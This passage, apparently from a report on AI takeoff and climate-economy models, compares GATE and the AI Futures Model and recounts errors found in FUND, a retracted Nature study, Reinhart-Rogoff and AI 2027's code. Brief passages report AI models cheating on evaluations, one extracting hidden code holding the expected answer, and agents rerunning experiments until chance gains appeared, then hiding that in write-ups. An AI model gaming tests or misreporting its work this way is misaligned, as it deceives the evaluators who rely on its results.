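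Finally, GATE combines all the tasks in the economy into output. The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much the others can raise output, which economists call a Baumol effect. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks, the people it displaced moved to the other 70%, and the stock of factories and machines stayed the same. GATE's default equation gives about 80% more output in this case than if people did every task. If AI did half the tasks, output would roughly triple, and at 90% it would rise about 45-fold. The planner invests part of the extra output in more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

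### The automation curve

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, starts at 10% in GATE. It stays there until effective compute, C, reaches a threshold, C₀. Above the threshold, each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do everything at a level T:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

The default for T is 10^36.5 operations, which Epoch took from Cotra's work on the brain. Users can set T anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. By default, the rise from C₀ to T covers the last 55% of the distance from that run to T, counted in tenfold steps. The table applies the formula to the default and to both ends of the range.

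| Effective compute | Share of tasks if T = 10^33 | If T = 10^36.5 | If T = 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^30 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^32 | 78% | 32% | 10% |
| 10^34 | 100% | 62% | 25% |
| 10^36 | 100% | 92% | 47% |

The first row is close to GATE's starting point, which is the best system of early 2025 given as much reasoning time as is useful. All three curves agree there, so no observation from that time could have distinguished between them. At 10^32, their estimates range from 10% to 78%. Weitzman's two damage curves also start close together and then diverge.

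At METR's growth rate of 13-fold a year, moving down one row of the table takes about 22 months. On the fastest curve, AI's share of all tasks rises from a third to more than three-quarters in that time, so there would be little time to act once evidence showed that this curve was right. The same is true of METR's small model.

GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how far automation will go. The planner considers several curves that are identical at first, some of which level off early. But the true curve always reaches 100%, because Epoch wanted to study the economics of reaching full automation.

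### GATE's results

At its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was $500 billion. GATE's investment figure is so high because employers pay workers around $50 trillion a year worldwide, and a planner who knows that full automation is coming will spend a great deal to bring it forward.

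Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, called the 23% figure extremely unlikely. They tried to slow growth in the model with three optional assumptions: developers invest as if research were worth a tenth of its true value, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three, the economy still grew 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their 20th-century peaks. The first two assumptions alone cut the initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap.

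The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE on their podcast and put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand (Benzell and Fradkin 2025, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*). Benzell noted that the 23% is a worldwide average, so people who mine ore by hand or clean houses would also need to become about that much more productive.

Benzell and Fradkin's objections to GATE's structure matter more, since Epoch doesn't defend the 23%. Benzell said that nothing in particular justifies the shape of the automation curve, and he wished the team had put more thought into it. He also objected to GATE using one number for how easily any task can replace any other. Trimming hedges and driving a bus get the same number as washing hair and cutting it, although a barber has to do the washing first. Fradkin added that automating a task may not raise output much. For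 example, software writes the transcripts of their podcast, but without it they would probably have no transcripts, so it saved nobody any work.

Benzell also said he had no idea where the 10% starting share came from, though the paper's appendix gives two sources. One is the share of world output spent on computing, which reached 0.1% by the 2000s and implies 10% automation if GATE's equations are correct. The other is a study that found that the task content of production changed by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Neither measures which tasks AI can do, so Benzell's complaint is still largely fair.

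In the same appendix, the tables and the text also give different values for several defaults. The software value of λ is 0.0625 in one place and 0.14 in another, and the ceiling on software efficiency is either 10,000 or 100,000 times the 2025 level. A reader trying to reproduce the 23% from the paper would have to guess which values Epoch used.

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's assumptions do, rather than as its own predictions. In the model's documentation, it recommends using GATE to study broad patterns. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choices, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a strange result persists. When Epoch announced *GATE* in March 2025, it also advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

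Yet Potlogea and Ho treat the results as evidence. They say the simulations make confident scepticism about AI-driven growth hard to rationalise and count at least somewhat in favour of investing more. In defence of the model, they note that critics attack it from both sides. Sceptics say it leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology. Some AI researchers call it too cautious because it has no technological progress outside AI and leaves little room for AI to improve its own software without a booming economy. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a model is roughly right, since its errors need not cancel out. Their better argument is that growth stayed rapid under all three brakes. But every one of those runs still ended in full automation, so the result supports only the narrower claim that if AI will eventually be able to do every task, growth will probably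 speed up well before it can.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows a leading AI company and leaves out the wider economy. Its inputs are growth in computing power and staff. It has three stages, which all use the same equations.

The first stage ends when AI can replace the company's whole coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to a task length that the modellers think is long enough for this. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers. It also allows each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. The AI Futures Project reasons that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must eventually become infinite.

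This last adjustment has a large effect. METR found that the parameter behind it could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, reported that assuming a plain exponential trend delayed his own result by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the date came forward to 2030. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

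The second stage concerns research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher at this and makes human researchers obsolete. How long that takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how short the company is of computing power for experiments, which take time to run even if the company has unlimited coders.

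In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all mental tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that the second and third stages together would take less than a year, and a 43% chance that they would take less than three years. Lifland raised these by hand to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

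The step from a time horizon to a working replacement for programmers plays the same role as GATE's automation curve. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would be enough, or whether AI would need to manage tasks that take 100 years. The second horizon is 1,200 times as long, a difference of about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring the longer one makes the forecast date more than three years later.

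The starting point has become uncertain too. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

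### When research speeds itself up

Takeoff models give very different results depending on whether progress in AI makes further progress easier or harder. Better AI means more research, but research uses up the easiest discoveries. Economists compare the two effects using the returns to research, r, which is λ/φ in the software equation above.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that research input rises in proportion to the level of software, A. If φ is 1, the equation simplifies to

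growth of A ∝ A^(r−1)

When r is 1, software improves at a steady rate, so every doubling takes the same time. When r is 1.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2 with each doubling, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% more time. If the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time after ten doublings is three months when r is 1.2 and four years when r is 0.8.

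With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Real software can't improve without limit, so GATE caps software efficiency and the AI Futures Model caps intelligence.

Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch estimates r at around 1.25, based on research across several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved, which corresponds to an r of about 0.74 in the simple equation. But in 38% of its simulations, each doubling was faster than the last. In 17%, doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 1.5. These conversions to r are rough because the AI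 Futures Project counts doublings of how much AI speeds up research, while the equation counts doublings of software efficiency.

The value of r alone does not determine how fast an acceleration would be. Epoch's r of 1.25 comes from a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.32, so the general exponent in the growth equation, λ − φ, is only 0.08. Each doubling then takes 5% less time than the last, and after ten doublings the doubling time has fallen by less than half. A government would have much longer to respond than if φ were 1 and r were the same.

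The models also differ in what they treat as research input, which in GATE is money. Epoch estimated that raising research spending by 1% raises the effective labour devoted to research by only about 0.35%, which lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 and the ratio of λ to φ from 1.25 to 0.44. Better software therefore cannot sustain an acceleration in GATE unless the economy also supplies much more money. Potlogea and Ho say that software efficiency could rise by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. In the AI Futures Model, AI researchers add to research directly, so a company could see rapid progress while the rest of the economy barely changed. Comparing only the two models' estimates of r would not reveal this structural difference.

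More data on past research can narrow the range for r but may not settle whether it exceeds 1, because the historical estimates come from periods when people did the research. Those estimates don't show whether thousands of AI researchers would find useful ideas at the same rate, or how often they would have to wait for computing power. Returns to chip research look much higher, at about 5.2 in Davidson's estimate from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. But the loop through hardware runs more slowly, because manufacturing new chips takes time, whereas a company can install new software on all its machines at once.

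### Compute projections and legal thresholds

A projection of training compute multiplies a few quantities. For example, a company might train a model for three months on a billion dollars' worth of chips. At GATE's starting price, those chips could perform 10^27 operations in a year, or 2.5 × 10^26 in three months. If they run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the training run uses 10^26 operations.

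Forecasters project compute by estimating how much companies will spend, how many chips factories can make, how much those chips will improve and how much electricity will be available. The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute to slow as companies approach limits on chip production, investment and energy. GATE represents most shortages with a general penalty for expanding fast. Its only specific limit related to energy is the heat that computers would give off if they used 1% of the Earth's annual energy budget. That limit allows 2 × 10^38 operations a year, about 20 billion times the compute available for running AI at the start of the model. GATE could therefore represent a shortage of power stations in 2028 only through the general penalty.

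Algorithmic progress turns this raw compute into effective compute. Studies cited in the GATE paper found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.

Lawmakers use compute thresholds because regulators can estimate compute before anyone has tested a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Planning how many staff a regulator needs therefore depends on a compute projection. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Both are 90% ranges, and the top of each is about three times the bottom.

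They also forecast that the number of models passing each threshold will grow every year. The number covered would be more predictable if the threshold moved with the frontier. For a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a moving threshold would drop models just as capable as those it used to cover.

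Fixed thresholds count raw operations, but the number needed for a given ability falls over time. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25 in two years at the halving rates above. A developer could then build a model with that ability without coming under California's rule. So a count of models above a threshold can understate how many developers have a dangerous ability, even if the compute forecast is accurate.

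### Company data as model inputs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

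A modeller would be tempted to enter the 46% as the share of research that AI can do. On METR's small curve, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, would give a 1/v of about 1.4. This is just below the fast end of METR's range, so full automation would come sooner than in almost all of METR's simulations.

However, METR's share covers all research tasks, whereas OpenAI's covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. People tend to keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong, so 46% is probably too high for research as a whole. The rise since March is even harder to interpret, because it understates the agents' progress if researchers now hand over harder tasks and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid. To use the number in a model, outsiders would need to know which tasks researchers kept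 for themselves.

Spending is easier to put into a model. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' bills reached $23,000 a day. Modellers who still measure research input by the number of staff leave out a large part of it. But spending is a poor measure of what the company got for its money.

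Epoch tested that more directly by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from rerunning the same method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

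Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups hid or played down the repetition. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short, so the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding one.

The two sets of results are compatible. Most of OpenAI's tasks were short and came from a person who had already decided what was worth doing. Epoch's agents had to decide that themselves, which is the skill that the second stage of the AI Futures Model concerns. The results suggest that AI is automating coding faster than research taste, which would make the second stage longer. This is weak evidence, since Epoch used only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

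Epoch's experiment also shows a risk of measuring progress by activity. OpenAI tracks how many experiments its researchers run and how many lines of code they change. Fable 5's repeated runs would have raised the experiment count without producing any new knowledge.

Outside evaluators can check some of this, but on terms the companies set. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the page, so modellers who use its results at least know about them.

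## Errors found after code and data were published

Once a model's code and data are public, anyone can check it without a company's permission, and people who have done so have found serious mistakes in influential models.

### A near-division by zero in FUND

The US government based its 2010 social cost of carbon, $21 a tonne, on three models. FUND gave the lowest estimate, $6, compared with $28 from DICE and $30 from a model called PAGE. FUND is far more complex than the other two, with 15 categories of damage in 16 regions. Its developers, Richard Tol and David Anthoff, publish its equations and code, so a critic can switch off one part of the model and run the rest.

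*Climate Damages in the FUND Model* (Ackerman and Munitz, 2012) examined each category of damage separately. It found that FUND projected a net benefit to farming from climate change, and that all the other damages together were only slightly larger than this benefit. The total was a small difference between two larger numbers, so it was sensitive to errors in either. For example, if farming gains $10 and everything else loses $12, the net cost is $2. If the true farming gain is $9, the net cost is $3, so overstating the gain by about a tenth hides a third of the cost.

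The flaw they found was in the equation for how temperature affects crops. In the documentation for version 3.9 of FUND, warming of T degrees changes a region's farm output by

A = δ₁T + δ₂T²

Two inputs determine δ₁ and δ₂. One is the change in output at 3.2°C of warming, here called a. The other is T_opt, the amount of warming at which the region's farms do best. The curve is flat at its peak, so δ₁ = −2δ₂T_opt, and putting this into the equation at 3.2°C gives

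δ₂ = a / (10.24 − 6.4 × T_opt)

The denominator of this fraction is zero when T_opt is 1.6°C. A curve of this shape that starts at zero and peaks at 1.6°C returns to zero at 3.2°C, so it can't fit a 1% loss of the region's output there. As T_opt approaches 1.6°C, the curve becomes absurdly steep. With T_opt at 1.5°C, farms gain 3.5% at the peak, and with T_opt at 1.59°C, they gain about 40%. With T_opt at 1.61°C, the curve flips over and farms lose about 40% at the supposedly ideal temperature.

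This matters because FUND draws T_opt at random in a Monte Carlo simulation instead of fixing it well away from 1.6°C. Ackerman and Munitz found that the problem occurred at highly probable values, and a few runs with T_opt very close to 1.6°C can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in the average. The 95% range for T_opt also extended to 17°C above and below current temperatures, which is not physically plausible.

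It is hard to say how far a repair would move the $6, because the extreme runs go in both directions. Farming clearly has a large effect on the total, since Dayaratna and colleagues later cut FUND's estimate by about a quarter just by making the crop benefit 30% larger. Even if the equation were fixed, its inputs would still be out of date. Ackerman and Munitz complained that the farming estimates relied on research from 1996 or earlier, and the documentation for version 3.9 still lists five studies from 1992 to 1996.

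Anthoff and Tol published a response, and Ackerman and Munitz replied. Tol also asked the journal to retract or correct the article, and the journal refused. According to Ackerman, in *The Tol controversy*, Tol then accused him of libel in letters to his employers and publishers. Ackerman says Tol also wrote to two Swedish ministers to demand that the Stockholm Environment Institute withdraw or rewrite the early version it had issued. Dozens of economists, including William Nordhaus, signed a statement calling the article a legitimate contribution. This account comes from one party to the dispute, but the journal's refusal and the economists' statement suggest that the critique was at least normal academic work.

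When Ackerman and Munitz criticised FUND again in 2016, the argument was calmer. In *Debating climate economics*, Tol (2016) wrote that their concerns were not new and that the two critics were repeating old mistakes, but he also listed a few improvements to FUND that they had prompted. Publishing the code had made their criticism possible, but it did not protect them from the dispute that followed.

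### One country's data in a global estimate

In April 2024 *Nature* published a study of climate damage, which it later retracted, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used regional economic records to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth, and projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change. With high emissions, the projected loss reached 62% in 2100.

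The estimate was about three times as large as earlier ones. *Nature* had posted the reviewers' reports, and one anonymous reviewer had admitted to having "a hard time in believing the results" before approving the paper. Solomon Hsiang, a Stanford economist, had a similar reaction, saying in GPS Daily's *Major climate GDP study under review after facing challenge* that most people consider even 20% a very big number. He and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, set out to replicate the result.

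Researchers removed one country at a time from the data and reran the analysis. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing any country except Uzbekistan barely changed the projections. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050. The dataset showed Uzbek output falling by almost 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures for the past 40 years range from a fall of 0.2% to growth of 7.7%.

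PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to Uzbekistan's figures for 1995–1999, which came from UN reports and were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. From 2000 the data came from Uzbekistan's own statistics agency. The switch between sources looked like an economic collapse, and the model's estimates of how weather affects the economy were fitted to it.

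Another critic, Schötz (2025), argued in *Matters Arising* that the study understated its uncertainty because it ignored how closely regional economies move together. If a hundred regions move together in groups of ten, for example, they hold only about as much information as ten independent regions, and the true margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be if all hundred were independent. Schötz, who was himself affiliated with PIK, found that the results were no longer statistically significant after he corrected for this.

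The three authors accepted most of the criticism and published a revised analysis, with data and code, on the day Hsiang's critique appeared in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates that spanned a change of data source, added a control for long-run economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated mid-century loss fell from 18.8% to 17.4%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the yearly damage at $32 trillion, down from $38 trillion but still about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

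Hsiang objected that the authors had changed the method and so returned to their original answer. His own 6% comes from removing Uzbekistan, which shows that the result depended on that country. It isn't a corrected estimate, because there is no reason to leave Uzbekistan out once its data have been repaired. It matters more how much of the 17% depends on the new control for economic trends, which was a choice and not a correction. PIK's summary doesn't show this, because it gives one figure for the data repair and the extra controls together. The authors do report that their revised result is less sensitive to removing Uzbekistan.

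*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and plan to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations faded with distance. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the broader finding and reports that the institute's own estimates, from different data, are of the same order of magnitude. This agreement gives some support for large damages but is too loose to distinguish 6% from 17%.

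### Central banks had already used the number

Many banks use climate scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors. In November 2024, less than seven months after the paper came out, the NGFS built it into a new damage function for its long-term scenarios. The old function covered only average temperature, while the new one also covered rainfall and temperature swings and let the damage persist for some years. The NGFS told users that projected losses had increased significantly as a result and attributed this to the latest scientific evidence (NGFS 2024).

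The critiques came out nine months later. The NGFS posted a notice that the authors had revised their work "with limited impacts on results". The central estimate had changed little, but the lower end of the likely range had fallen from 11% to 6%, which matters to a bank that wants to know how sure it can be of a loss. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account, promised a new method by the end of 2026 and said that an independent scientific committee would advise on future scenarios. As of 19 October 2026, the NGFS had not listed the new long-term scenarios among its publications.

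The NGFS had recorded where the damage function entered its scenarios, so it could identify exactly which results were affected. NGFS (2025) lists them by model and type of output. The short-term scenarios and those that covered only the effects of climate policy did not use that damage function, so a bank could keep using them.

The new function also drew criticism from people with a direct stake in its estimates. According to EDHEC, an analyst named Hopper published a critique in 2026 on the website of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Hopper argued that the study had exaggerated the damage by adding up delayed effects over several years without letting them fade. Banks have reason to prefer lower estimates, but anyone with the data can test the argument because it concerns a specific step in the calculation.

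### A spreadsheet error

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of rich countries with public debt above 90% of output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the result, so he asked for the spreadsheet, and Reinhart and Rogoff sent it.

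In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two of his professors reported that a spreadsheet formula in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's "Growth in a Time of Debt" had left out five countries. They corrected the formula, restored years of data that the paper had excluded, and changed how the countries were weighted. Average growth in countries with public debt above 90% of GDP rose from the published −0.1% to 2.2%. The formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the change, and the rest came from decisions about which data to use and how to average them. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error, defended the other decisions and maintained that high debt goes with slower growth. The EDHEC Climate Institute cites their paper as an example of an honest mistake by famous economists.

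### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a timelines model, a forerunner of the AI Futures Model. It released the code, about 300 lines, and a description of the method, and it advertised payments for criticism of the model. The timelines model forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

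The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which it sets at 15 minutes, and extends it to the horizon that each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and a co-author chose a month and a half. The forecasters gave a 45% probability to a curve that grows faster than exponentially, which they described in words as one where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal turned the description into an equation (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*).

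Let T₀ be the time the first doubling takes and α the reduction each time, here 0.1. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The total time for n doublings is

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)^n] / α

Solving this for n gives the number of doublings after a time t. The time horizon H is the starting horizon H₀ doubled that many times:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The term in brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = T₀/α. A number close to zero raised to a negative power is very large, so the horizon becomes infinite when the term reaches zero. The model's first doubling takes 4.5 months, so this happens after 45 months, around the start of 2029.

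The horizon becomes infinite at time T₀/α however capable AI is at the start, because that expression does not include the starting horizon, H₀. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach ten working years of 2,000 hours each, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
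|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 36.9 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42.1 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

A Reddit user had already tried something similar with the real code. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and a much weaker AI would be at a much earlier and slower part of the same curve. With this adjustment, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need 16 years for its first doubling, and its horizon would become infinite after 163 years. This is a reasonable defence of the curve,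 but the published code did not make the adjustment, so a user who changed the starting horizon got a misleading date. Even halving the horizon to 7.5 minutes should delay the date when it becomes infinite by five months, but in the code it caused no delay.

titotal's broader objection was that the data could not support any particular curve. He fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three parameters, and they fitted about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. He then drew six curves with different stories behind them, and their dates for a superhuman coder ran from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog.

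### A bug that a backcast exposed

The code also speeds up research as AI improves, using a multiplier that equals 1 when AI gives no help. Lifland's median estimates were about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time of a superhuman coder. titotal ran this part of the model backwards to 2022 and got about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. The co-author estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in 2022–2024.

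The AI Futures Project found the cause in how the code filled in the values between start and finish. Halfway through, the code took the geometric mean of the two multipliers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the gain above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

In the published model, AI therefore tripled the speed of research at a point where the model's author believed it would less than double it. Fixing this line delays the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. titotal noticed the mistake by comparing what the code produced with what the forecasters said they believed. The write-up was too vague to show which formula Lifland intended, so someone reading only the code would have seen the formula without knowing it was wrong.

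### Where the write-up and the code differed

The model's second and preferred method was supposed to start from RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. In the write-up, a curve fitted to past scores predicted when AI would match the best human performance. titotal found that the code never used this curve and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

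titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word when he found the forecasters' dates in a table he had overlooked. The AI Futures Project says that its text never claimed to use the curve directly, and that readers could have worked this out because the forecasters gave different dates. It agreed that the text was unclear and rewrote it. It also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, blamed time pressure and left the step out of its next model. Replacing a fitted curve with a judgement is a normal thing for forecasters to do, but readers who saw a curve fitted to data would have thought the forecast rested on more evidence than it did.

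The forecasters labeled the model's more cautious growth curve "exponential", but the code applied the research multiplier to it as well, so over time it also grew faster than exponentially. They have since added a note to their write-up.

The most widely shared graph did not come from the model. It showed METR's data with a curve running up to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, later cited new AI systems that landed near this curve as support for the forecast. After titotal complained, Lifland compared the curve with real runs of the model and agreed that it was not representative.

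Much later, the AI Futures Project found another bug in the graph. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The wrong curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical run. The forecasters point out that the new AI systems would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if the graph had shown a real run. They may be right about the direction of the error's effect, but anyone who took the graph as a test of the model was comparing the data with a different curve.

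### What changed after the critique

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. It then calculated the effect of all the fixes and improvements they had suggested and a few smaller ones of its own. With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

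How much this change matters depends on how the number is used. Someone deciding whether 2027 was worth preparing for would reach much the same conclusion at 30% as at 55%, and the forecasters stress this. But the fixes nearly doubled the time between publication and the median date, from 28 months to 55. The forecasters' personal medians were already later than the model's original median. Lifland expected the factors left out of the model to cause delays on balance, so his median was 2030, which was closer to the corrected result than the model's original result was.

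The forecasters now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45% probability. Besides arguing that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, they point to the skills that long tasks require. A one-minute task mostly needs specific knowledge, while a project lasting years mostly needs planning, splitting work into parts and noticing mistakes. Those skills are much the same from one long project to the next, so an AI that acquires them should improve at many long tasks at once.

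titotal thinks long tasks may be harder for AI to learn, because current systems depend on examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week's work by following instructions and copying code, he argues, but a year's work takes someone with experience. At the time of the reply, METR's tests contained no task that took people longer than 30 hours, so neither side had measurements from the range in dispute. Lifland tried estimating how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the model. The answers suggested that the curve was too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones. He found no better function of similar simplicity and kept the old one.

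titotal's conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on a model like this. The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid such decisions. Someone who chooses a long law degree is already betting that AI will not make it worthless, and a flawed model is better than no model. This is convincing only if people treat the model as one source among several, as the forecasters say they do themselves. They have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

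### Who looks, and when

Hsiang's team examined the Kotz study because a 62% loss seemed far too high. If the same data error had raised the loss from 18% to 23%, the result would have agreed with earlier work and might not have been examined as closely. Open code and data are therefore most useful for finding errors that produce surprising results. This limitation matters especially for AI forecasts, because experts disagree so much that almost any date between next year and 2050 looks plausible to some of them.

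People also tend to check a number after it has spread. titotal had been happy to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and he looked at the code only because the scenario kept spreading. By then, almost a million people had visited its website. The Kotz paper was the second most cited climate paper in the media in 2024, but its critics did not publish until August 2025. *Nature* had corrected the units in some figures in July 2024, but the Uzbek error remained.

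Checking someone else's model takes skill and a lot of time. The physicist titotal worked in his spare time, and his critique was almost as long as the write-up it examined. A $500 payment does not cover that much work, but it is a sign that critics are welcome. Ackerman received no such welcome when he examined FUND. A larger bounty would attract more people to look for bugs. It would help less with disputes like the one over the growth curve, because nobody can show that a curve is wrong the way Lifland could show that 3.06 should have been 1.87.

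The tests that exposed these mistakes were simple, and the modellers could have run them before publishing. Hsiang's team left out one country at a time, titotal ran a model backwards (a backcast), and a Reddit user entered an absurd starting value. The AI Futures Project says it would have noticed and fixed its bug if it had tried the backcast first.

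## Recording assumptions and expert judgement

Published code shows which numbers a model uses, but rarely where they came from or why the modellers chose them. In 2015 Richard Rosen complained in *Nature Climate Change* that peer-reviewed papers based on climate-economy models did not list their inputs in full. Robertson made a similar complaint in 2021. Both said that modellers hid value judgements among the technical inputs. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, had raised this concern in 1997, when he asked in the title of a paper whether such models were a rational tool or an "opaque screen hiding value-laden assumptions".

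### What climate modellers wrote down

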